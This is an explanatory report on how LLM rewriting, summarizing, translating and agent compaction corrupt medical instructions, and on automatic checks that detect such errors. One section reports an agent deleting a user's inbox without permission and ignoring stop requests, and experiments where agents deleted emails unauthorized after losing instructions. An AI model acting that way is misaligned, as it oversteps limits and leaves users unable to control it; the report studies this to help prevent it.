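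The analysis took place in July 2024, and newer models probably do better. But the result also matters for the patient versions discussed earlier, which start from a discharge summary. If an LLM wrote that summary too, any errors it made become part of the source. Someone would have to check the hospital notes to find them, because comparing the patient version with the summary won't expose them.

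### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note or letter, so it can transcribe a word wrongly before it summarizes anything. About 40% of general practitioners in the United Kingdom say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh.

Patients have found errors that their clinicians missed. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 stories for its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, a health professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo.

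Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes other cases that the watchdog collected. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had demyelination. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A fourth recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

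These stories can't be used to estimate an error rate because the 44 people chose to respond. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes, and one patient found a scribe's letter more accurate than some earlier ones. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of scribes recommended by the provincial government on two simulated consultations. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

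A simulation has the advantage that the testers know exactly what the speakers said. A real consultation is spoken, so if nobody keeps the recording, a clinician can check the note only against memory.

### Conclusions broader than the source

Summaries can also make a claim broader than it was in the source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. The study looked for three changes: a quantity such as "most" or "75%" disappeared, the past tense became the present, or a finding became a recommendation.

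Repeated summarizing could turn a trial result into an instruction that nobody gave. Suppose a leaflet reports that most of the 60 adults in a trial took two medicines together without bleeding. A summary might turn this into "The two medicines are safe together", and a later one into "You can take the two medicines together".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion that was broad in one of these ways, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of its summaries did. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in summaries by human experts. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions.

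The count includes changes that are often harmless, such as "reduced" to "reduces", and the models date from 2023 to early 2025. Still, the result for the accuracy prompt is another reason to name the details that must be kept instead of just asking for accuracy.

### Twenty edits in a row

Safety texts rarely stay as they were first written. A hospital may shorten a leaflet, reorder it, add a new medicine and update the telephone numbers, perhaps using an LLM each time. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test of this kind of editing. The test has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and recipes.

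Judging thousands of edited documents would normally require a correct version of each one. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with one that undoes it. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. It then receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is an error. The method extends back-translation, in which a translated text is translated back into its original language and compared with the original.

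A program then compares the two versions. For recipes, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The main test chains ten of these round trips, making 20 steps. Each step is a new session in which the model receives the current documents and one instruction. It doesn't receive the original again, so it can't reliably restore what an earlier step damaged.

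The table shows the average score, out of 100, for four of the 19 models. A severe failure is a round trip in which the score falls by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Runs with a severe failure by step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
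| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three strongest models lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest more often kept an item but got it wrong, which is harder to notice.

If the loss were even, each step would remove a fraction r of what was left, and after 20 steps:

(1 − r)^20 = 0.75, so r = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

That averages 1.4% a step, but the three models lost about 5% in the first two steps and less than 1% in the last two. The loss may have slowed partly because the same damage can't happen twice.

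### Why spot checks miss the damage

Individual runs were far less smooth than the averages. Most round trips caused little or no damage, while severe failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Stronger models had fewer of these failures and had them later.

A good first result is therefore weak evidence that later ones will be good. With GPT-5.4, 86% of runs got through the first round trip without a severe failure, but 48% of those runs had one later. Random checks aren't much better, since checking two of ten round trips will find a single bad one only one time in five. Comparing the whole final text with the original can find the damage whichever edit caused it.

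Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Most discharge instructions are closer to the shorter length, so the 25% average probably overstates the risk for them. GPT-5.4's overall final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when unrelated files were removed from the prompt, and fell from 71.5 to 68.3 when the model had tools for editing files and running code, although the researchers used only a basic set of tools.

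DELEGATE-52 can't measure summarizing or simplifying directly, because nobody can reconstruct a full text from its summary. It also can't show which half of a round trip (an edit and its reversal) failed, or whether the first half was any good. A partial edit may be easier to undo, which could make the scores too favorable, and an LLM judge classified about one step in six as partial. On the other hand, 20 steps in the test amount to ten edits and ten reversals, and a hospital wouldn't normally reverse every edit it made.

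Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which responds to some of the public reaction to the results, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The test does not measure whether users got their work done, and commercial systems can add checks that reduce the damage. These are fair limits on the 25% figure, but a clinician who pastes a leaflet into a chatbot has such checks only if someone has added them.

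Models are also improving quickly. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions are 16 months apart. Models released since then probably lose less.

### Repeated translation and paraphrase

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small LLMs translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. Here is what happened to a news item that went through Thai, in shortened form:

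| Round | Content |
|---|---|
| Original | Lorry driver fined after slabs fall off the lorry and wreck a car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | Lorry driver fined after a slab falls off and damages a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | Bus fined $50,000 after a large rock falls off it |
| 50 | Bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it |
| 100 | Small car receives $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hits it |

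The number 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on news texts more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as when translating through French. In a harder test, two models passed each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. By the tenth round, the original supported only about 5% of the statements in the new version. Paraphrasing in English also changed the facts, even though the prompt asked the models to preserve the full meaning.

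Stricter prompts reduced the loss. So did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature near zero, accuracy on the French route dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Peters and Chin-Yee also found fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero. But a stable output can still contain the same mistake every time.

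The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and few real texts go through 100 rounds. Still, it seems sensible to make each new version from the source text instead of from the last rewrite. Corrections that a reviewer made to the last version can then disappear, but storing approved sentences for reuse, as the National Weather Service did, prevents some of these losses.

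### Instructions that an agent loses

The instructions given to an AI system can also drift. An agent, which is an LLM that carries out a task with tools such as file or email access, can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of its work approaches that limit, the software has a model summarize the record, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The user's instructions are part of the record, so they may be lost if the summary doesn't repeat them.

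A hospital might ask an agent to simplify 200 leaflets, leave every dose unchanged and publish nothing without approval. After compaction, the agent's context might contain only the instruction to simplify leaflets.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, apparently had a similar problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that she had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. In another post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, she explained that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

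This explanation is her own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. She had not fully worked out the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted the instructions to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop.

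In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. Before compaction, it deleted emails without permission in none of the 100 sessions, but after compaction it did so in 30.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those 25 ended in unauthorized deletions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 in which the instruction was lost (37%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

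In wider tests, the summaries retained an average of 17% of such instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of users' requirements survived the next compaction. The two figures are less contradictory than they look. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and placed a single instruction at the start of a very long record, often assembled from separate conversations. Many of the requirements in the coding sessions described the product itself, and these survived best:

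| Type of requirement | Lost at compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but a prohibition may appear only in the user's message. Salle and colleagues also tested programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. In most comparisons, summarizing more often had little effect on task scores, so an agent can lose a rule and still score well.

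Keeping the rules outside the summary works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each instruction from the user's messages into a separate list, which the software added after every compaction. The list retained more than 90% of the instructions, and the tested model then followed them in 93% to 96% of cases. Someone rewriting many leaflets can get a similar effect by starting a new session for each one and supplying the source, the list of critical details and the rules. Publishing should also require an approval that the agent cannot give itself.

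## Checking one rewritten text against its source

Reviewers need to find out what a rewrite changed before they approve it. Automatic checks can help, though no single check finds everything. It makes sense to run the quickest ones first, so that a text that fails can go back for correction before anyone spends more time on it.

The short first version of the invented medicine sheet is enough to show how the checks work:

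> Take one 5 mg tablet by mouth once a day for 7 days. Do not take ibuprofen. Do not drive for 24 hours. If you pass black stools, go to the emergency department.

Suppose an LLM edits it and returns this:

> Take one 5 mg tablet by mouth with food once a day for 7 days. Do not take ibuprofen for 24 hours. If you pass black stools, go to the emergency department.

The rewrite reads well, but it adds "with food", puts a time limit on the ibuprofen ban and leaves out driving.

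### Rules for numbers, units and words

A comparison of numbers and units would find no problem because none has changed, and a drug-name check would pass because ibuprofen is still there. A negation count would raise an alarm because the source contains "do not" twice and the rewrite only once. A list of required words, drawn from the table of critical details, would show that "drive" is missing. None of these rules would flag "with food" or show that the 24 hours is now attached to the wrong prohibition.

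The most thorough test of such rules is *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), which planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery operator manuals translated into 24 languages, for example by changing a service interval from 30 hours to 300. A program that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error and raised alerts on only 0.8% of the unmodified text, but it also flagged 38% of 432 harmless edits. Nearly all of these false alarms came from thousands separators or the spelling "N·m" for "Nm", so a program that handled these variants could avoid most of them. Unit conversions are harder to check, and Oksanen's program did not check them.

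Rules that check for particular words work less well across languages. In Oksanen's manuals, translators often used a plain command where the English had "must". About 40% of the English passages containing a word like this had no equivalent word in a faithful back-translation, so a rule requiring one would raise many false alarms. Counting negations is also unreliable in languages such as Czech, where one negative statement can contain two negative words.

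One remedy is to compare the texts statement by statement. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes rules that match each statement in a clinical summary with one in the patient's record, then check separately for differences in negation, quantity and timing. Applied to the medicine sheet, this method would pair the two ibuprofen sentences and could flag the new time limit. But it depends on matching the right statements, which is difficult.

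In Jayaraman's test of a prescription-reading app, a safeguard caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors. It searched the 50 characters around each drug name for numbers and replaced the model's frequency and duration with them. This corrected ten fields and made one wrong in one version of the app, but corrected five and made five wrong in another. For example, it changed atorvastatin from once a day to twice a day because the search had reached the line for metformin.

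In a later version of the app, Jayaraman limited the search to each medicine's own line, and dosing errors fell from 12 to 3. The test used only 15 invented prescriptions, so it can't show how common the problem is, but any program that matches numbers by their position on the page could make the same mistake. The safeguard also overwrote the model's answer, whereas a program that only flags a mismatch can't introduce a wrong dose.

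### Entailment in both directions

An entailment check tests whether one statement follows from another. Typically, a program splits one text into single statements, and a small language model checks whether each one follows from the other text.

The program has to do this in both directions. Testing the rewrite's statements against the source finds additions, and testing the source's statements against the rewrite finds omissions. A perfect model would give these results for the faulty sheet:

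| Statement | Taken from | Follows from the other text? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablet with food | Rewrite | No | Addition |
| Do not take ibuprofen for 24 hours | Rewrite | Yes | None |
| Do not take ibuprofen | Source | No | Omission |
| Do not drive for 24 hours | Source | No | Omission |

The ibuprofen sentences show why the check has to run in both directions. The source bans ibuprofen with no time limit, which includes the first 24 hours, so the rewrite's 24-hour ban follows from it. But the source's ban doesn't follow from the rewrite, which would allow ibuprofen on the second day.

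Real models are less reliable, especially when the wording changes a lot. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared a small entailment model with an LLM. On text that stayed close to its source, the small model found 92.7% of the errors and the LLM 91.5%, and the small model raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their source, the small model's balanced accuracy was 0.522, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A small model may therefore be good enough for checking light edits, but it is a poor choice for plain-language versions, which paraphrase almost everything.

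Automated checks can also miss changes in negation. In *MedFabric* (2026), a detector that compared medical statements with evidence caught 76.5% of changed numbers and doses but only 58.8% of single-word negation changes. Counting negations is crude but still worth doing alongside an entailment check.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide a partial loss. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in hospital summaries, has an LLM assign one of three labels to each source sentence. In one example, the record describes how doctors removed a breathing tube, while the summary mentions only that they removed it. The source sentence gets the middle label because the summary keeps the event but omits the method. The same label would fit the ibuprofen ban.

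Some of the additions the check finds will be useful. "Black stools can be a sign of bleeding" doesn't follow from the medicine sheet, but it might persuade a patient to go to the hospital. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which additions to keep.

An entailment model trained only on English can't compare an English source with a Somali translation. The checker needs either a multilingual model or a translation of the Somali back into English.

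### Back-translation

Back-translation lets a clinician who reads only English check a translation by comparing two English texts. If the Spanish version of the medicine sheet tells patients to take ibuprofen, the back-translation should be "Take ibuprofen".

Translating a text back into its original language exposes most of the serious errors but can hide some. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information and translated the results back into English with Google Translate. GPT-4 judged that 90% of altered meanings, 88% of harmful additions and 87% of omissions were still visible.

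Translation errors can disappear when the text is translated back, because a translation system tends to produce sentences that are likely in the target language, and the correct instruction is often more likely than the faulty one. Copying can also hide an error. If a Spanish label wrongly keeps the English word "once", a Spanish reader will read it as "eleven", but the system may copy the word and return the correct "once a day".

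Training a back-translator on an organization's own documents can make it much worse at revealing errors in a translation. Oksanen tested a small LLM as a back-translator before and after training it on one manufacturer's manuals. Its English output showed 94% of weakened obligations ("should" for "must") before training but only 30% after. In one case, the altered Estonian text said that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model had learned the manuals' usual wording and returned "must".

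Meanwhile, the model's scores on standard measures of translation quality went up. Anyone who chose a back-translator by those scores would have picked the version that hid more errors. Hospitals that adapt a translation service with their own documents, as Seattle Children's did for Vietnamese, should use a different, general system for the back-translation.

Back-translation can also create errors. A forecaster who saw Facebook translate a correct Spanish term for "storm surge" as "cyclonic dizziness" might have replaced the Spanish term. If a back-translation looks wrong, someone who knows the language should read the translation itself before anyone changes it.

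Software can score how similar the back-translation is to the original. Oksanen cites research in which such scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of individual sentences, so a clinician checking one leaflet should read the back-translation.

### Asking the same questions of both texts

Someone who compares two long English texts can easily overlook a changed word. AskQE, the method that Ki and colleagues developed, turns the comparison into questions with short answers. It processes a translation from English one sentence at a time:

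1. GPT-4o extracts simple facts from the source sentence, such as "The tablet contains 5 mg".
2. A small entailment model keeps the facts that follow from the sentence. On average, about 3.1 of 3.6 facts remain.
3. Another LLM writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, worked best.
4. The same LLM answers the questions from the source sentence.
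5. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the LLM answers the questions again from that version.
6. A program scores the similarity of each pair of answers and averages the scores.

The final score is:

AskQE = [D(a₁, b₁) + D(a₂, b₂) + … + D(a_N, b_N)] ÷ N

Here N is the number of questions, a is an answer from the source, b is the answer to the same question from the back-translation, and D is the similarity between a and b. One measure of similarity is word-level F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers, and runs from 0 to 1.

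Suppose a Spanish translation of the medicine sheet changes 5 mg to 50 mg. The questions for its first sentence might be:

| Question | Answer from source | Answer from back-translation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each time? | one | one | 1 |
| What is the strength of the tablet? | 5 mg | 50 mg | 0.5 |
| How should you take it? | by mouth | by mouth | 1 |
| How often should you take it? | once a day | once a day | 1 |
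| For how long? | 7 days | 7 days | 1 |

The second row exposes the wrong dose to anyone who reads it. The average is still 0.90.

The questions can also reveal errors that a number check would miss. One of the team's test sentences reported that 2,692 of 7,162 COVID-19 patients had an underlying condition or risk factor and 4,470 had none. The altered Spanish version swapped the two groups but kept every number. The answer to how many patients had a condition was 2,692 in the source and 4,470 in the back-translation.

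This sentence comes from ContraTICO, a test set that Ki and colleagues built from 971 English sentences about COVID-19 and their translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. GPT-4o altered each translation in eight ways. Five were minor, such as a misspelling, and three were critical: a harmful addition, an omission and an altered meaning. The average F1 was 0.815 for spelling errors and 0.496 for altered meanings, so the method separated the two.

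It did much worse with additions. In the team's test of the entailment step, harmful additions scored 0.809 and harmless ones 0.814. This is probably because all the questions come from the source, so few touch on anything new in the translation. No question about the medicine sheet would cover whether to take the tablet with food. Checking that the source entails the rewrite is still necessary.

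The team also tested AskQE on BioMQM, a collection of machine-translated biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. The differences were much smaller there, with the average F1 falling from 0.736 for passages with neutral issues to 0.688 for those with critical errors. AskQE's best version agreed with the human ratings more closely than three other automatic measures did, but its rank correlation was only 0.265, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

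Ki and colleagues then simulated a decision to accept or reject each translation. Decisions based on AskQE's F1 score matched those based on the human ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the other measures. But a much simpler rule, with a limit of five mismatched answers, did almost as well, at 74.19%. AskQE wrote an average of only 3.4 questions per passage, so that rule must have accepted nearly everything. The simulation also gave wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equal weight, although only a wrong acceptance could harm a patient.

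AskQE is probably more useful as a list of mismatched answers for someone to read than as a score. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) shows users the questions and both sets of answers in a table. The GPT-4o part of generating them cost less than a dollar for all 971 sentences.

### A second LLM as judge

An LLM can also compare the source with the rewrite and report the differences. It handles paraphrase better than a small entailment model, and a multilingual LLM can read a translation directly.

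The judge needs to see the source, though many standard judging prompts include only the user's request and the answer. Kumar and colleagues, who tested the small entailment model, also compared three LLM judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. The worst judge with the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision that the judge had gained from seeing the source. It is probably best to give the judge the source and the rewrite, and to leave out any earlier leaflet that might serve as a model answer.

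Even with the source, LLM judges are bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of using a judge to compare clinical notes with consultation transcripts. Each test pair consisted of a good note and a copy with one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the faulty copy a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The team suggests that judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text for them to examine.

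Having the LLM list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one helped, but it still missed most of the omissions. A multi-step version of this procedure detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the good notes. A single long prompt detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

A medicine sheet should be easier to check because its writer has already listed the important facts, whereas Fox and colleagues' systems had to work them out from a whole conversation. The judge can then answer a narrow question about each fact, such as "Does the rewrite tell the reader not to drive for 24 hours?" It should also quote the sentence that supports its answer, which makes a false "yes" easier to spot.

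### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one LLM rewrites a text and another checks it, both may misunderstand the same phrase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem with clinical text.

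Using a judge from another company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make the second opinion independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

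effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, ρ was 0.56, which gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The judges were comparing general chatbot responses, so the figures may differ for medical instructions. Still, a hospital shouldn't treat approval by three LLMs as three separate confirmations.

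Different kinds of checks should be less likely to miss the same errors. Oksanen also trained an LLM to compare translations with the English, and it detected 91% of the planted errors. But it missed every case where the unit of a tightening torque changed from Nm to N, all of which the simple unit rule caught.

### Why one failed detail should block release

Combining the results of these checks in one score can hide a dangerous error. The 50 mg example has an AskQE score of 0.90, which is higher than the average of 0.815 for ContraTICO translations whose only fault was a spelling error. A threshold low enough to accept typical spelling errors would therefore also accept a tenfold overdose. The problem is worse in longer texts, because the same single error among 20 questions would still leave an average of 0.975.

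Rating checklists have the same weakness. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone altered a medical answer to make a dose a hundred times too high. An LLM gave the original and altered versions indistinguishable scores when it graded them against the same list of criteria. In a separate test, criteria that checked specific medical facts were the most useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing those criteria raised the share of difficult pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

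Averages can also hide problems with a system's input. Jayaraman's app rejected a photograph if the text-reading software's average confidence for the page was too low. In 15 photographs, the software detected no prescription lines, but 11 of them still passed because the average was based on the other text on the page.

A safer rule is to check each critical detail separately and block the text if any of them fails. Give a detail a 1 if it passes every check and a 0 if it fails any. The text can go forward only if:

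c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ = 1

If any detail scores 0, the product is 0, however good the rest of the text is. Translation companies do the same when they automatically fail a text for one critical error. The faulty medicine sheet would fail on two of its nine critical details, the ibuprofen ban and the driving ban. "With food" isn't on the list of critical details, so a second rule should send any addition unsupported by the source to a reviewer.

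These checks can also block correct medicine sheets. If they wrongly fail a correct detail 3% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will block 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%, of correct sheets. A rule that is too broad can make this worse. In Ki and colleagues' simulation, decisions matched the human ratings only 42.16% of the time when the limit was set at one mismatched answer. A harmless difference, such as "clean your hands" instead of "wash your hands", could count as a mismatch. Restricting the rule to critical details should avoid many of these false alarms, and a reviewer can clear the rest quickly if the system shows the two passages side by side.

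The rule also can't block an error that every check misses. None of these studies tested the rule on patient instructions, so it is unknown how many good leaflets it would delay or how many dangerous ones it would still let through.

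## Benchmarks: how well automatic detectors find dangerous errors

Before relying on an automatic check, a hospital needs to know how many dangerous errors it misses and how often it flags a correct text. Researchers measure both with a benchmark, a collection of texts that people have already marked as correct or faulty.

Ideally, a benchmark would contain errors that a system really made, but collecting these takes a lot of expert reading. In Seattle, 7% of the machine-translated Spanish sections contained a clinically impactful error. At that rate, experts would have to read more than 1,400 sections to find 100 faulty ones. Many benchmark builders therefore insert errors into good texts. This gives them as many errors as they want, in known places, but inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

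Benchmarks also need severity labels. Without them, a detector that catches nine misspellings but misses one dosage error that could cause an overdose scores 90%. Annotators need to agree on the errors they mark, because a detector can't match both experts when their labels conflict.

### Why similarity scores miss single words

The best-known automatic score, BLEU, compares a machine translation with a professional one. It takes the share of the machine's words that also occur in the professional version, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

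BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A further factor lowers the score if the machine's version is shorter. Suppose the professional version is "Take one tablet by mouth twice a day with food for seven days". (The example is in English to make it easier to follow.)

| Machine's version | Effect | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet by mouth once a day with food for seven days | Halves the daily dose | 0.76 |
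| Swallow one tablet two times each day at meals for one week | None | 0 |

The dangerous version differs from the professional one by one word, so it matches 12 of 13 words, 10 of 12 word pairs, 8 of 11 three-word sequences and 6 of 10 four-word sequences. The safe version shares no three-word sequence with the professional one, so its BLEU score is zero. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over many sentences at once, so a single wrong word has even less effect.

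Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, give an example in which a diagnosis of *Schistosoma mansoni*, a parasitic worm, becomes hepatitis A while the rest of the sentence stays the same. They propose a score that gives extra weight to medical keywords:

score = α × (keywords kept ÷ keywords required) + (1 − α) × similarity

This helps, but the score is still an average. With α at 0.5, a text that kept nine of ten keywords and had a similarity of 0.95 would score 0.925, even if the missing keyword was the name of the drug.

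COMET, the neural measure that the National Weather Service used, can recognize a correct paraphrase because its developers trained it on translations that people had rated for quality, but it is poor at finding isolated errors. In 2022, the organizers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used a version of COMET to rank 17,280 German translations, 5.5% of which contained an inserted critical error. They treated the lowest-ranked 5.5% as faulty and reported that this found only 16% of the altered translations.

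These scores can still help track a service's quality over time. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* recommends COMET and chrF++, which compares sequences of characters, for routine monitoring, with people reviewing a sample about once a month. A falling average might reveal that an update has made the service worse, but the average can't show whether a particular leaflet is safe.

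Anyaegbuna and colleagues also value automatic scores for languages with few expert raters. But these are often the languages that systems translate worst, and therefore the ones that most need human raters. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) describes a test of medical translations into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. The team calculated three overlap scores for 100 documents but also had two Tetun-speaking health professionals rate them, because the scores can't directly establish whether the translations preserved the medical information.

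### The Colorado study

*Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study that compared automatic scores with clinicians' judgments of instructions that LLMs had translated into Spanish. The team calculated BLEU, two other overlap scores (NIST and ROUGE) and a similarity score based on medical concepts.

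The automatic scores were often good for translations in which clinicians had found problems. They frequently failed to reveal mistranslated medicine instructions, missing return precautions, and mistakes in negation or urgency. One researcher gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which leaves most of the words unchanged. Scores based on meaning could also be poor at distinguishing "daily" from "twice daily".

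In a framework called MQM, people mark errors by type and severity. William Mundo, who led the study, said that MQM also often suggested high quality where clinicians disagreed. Structured human review may therefore miss clinical errors too if the reviewers lack clinical knowledge or the error categories don't fit.

The team presented the study at a conference in 2026. Lammert doesn't give the number of translations or any error rates, so the study supports the argument against similarity scores but doesn't show how often they fail. The researchers still recommend automatic scores for choosing between models. Even that seems risky with BLEU, since a model that paraphrases well could score lower than one that copies the professional wording but gets the dose wrong.

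### Critical error detection

Critical error detection replaces the similarity score with a yes-or-no question: does this translation contain at least one critical error? The detector sees the source and the translation but no professional version, as it would in ordinary use. WMT's *Shared Task* defines a critical error as a misleading change of meaning that may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial consequences. The 2021 competition had five categories:

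- toxic language
- health or safety risks
- names
- sentiment or negation
- numbers, dates and units

*How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists how many faulty translations the three main English-German datasets contain. The table covers the development pairs, which researchers keep out of the training data and use for testing.

| Dataset | Text | Errors | Pairs | Pairs with a critical error |
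|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | Comments by Wikipedia users | Real | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| WMT-22 | News commentary | Inserted | 17,280 | 951 (5.5%) |
| SynCED-EnDe | Texts from 2024 and 2025 | Inserted | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The 2022 competition used different categories: additions, deletions, wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, 2022). The software that inserted the errors could reverse the meaning only of English translations, so a detector could score perfectly on the German ones without ever having to notice a missing "not". The 5.5% share of inserted errors isn't a measured error rate, because the organizers deliberately kept it low to reflect how rare such errors are in practice.

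Simple accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 94.5% of the WMT-22 pairs. Researchers therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of faulty translations the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of good translations it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. An MCC of 1 means the detector is always right, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means it is always wrong. The detector that never flags anything gets 0 by convention.

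*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (February 2026) compares several detectors on all three datasets. "Trained" in the table means the researchers trained the model further on this task. XLM-R-large is an older model and much smaller than GPT-4o.

| Detector | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
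| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The trained GPT-4o-mini had the best result on WMT-21, the only dataset with real errors, with an MCC of just 0.51. The other scores in the paper imply that it wrongly flagged about 105 of the 700 good translations and found about 195 of the 300 faulty ones, so about a third of the critical errors would have reached the reader.

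### Why inserted errors are easier to find

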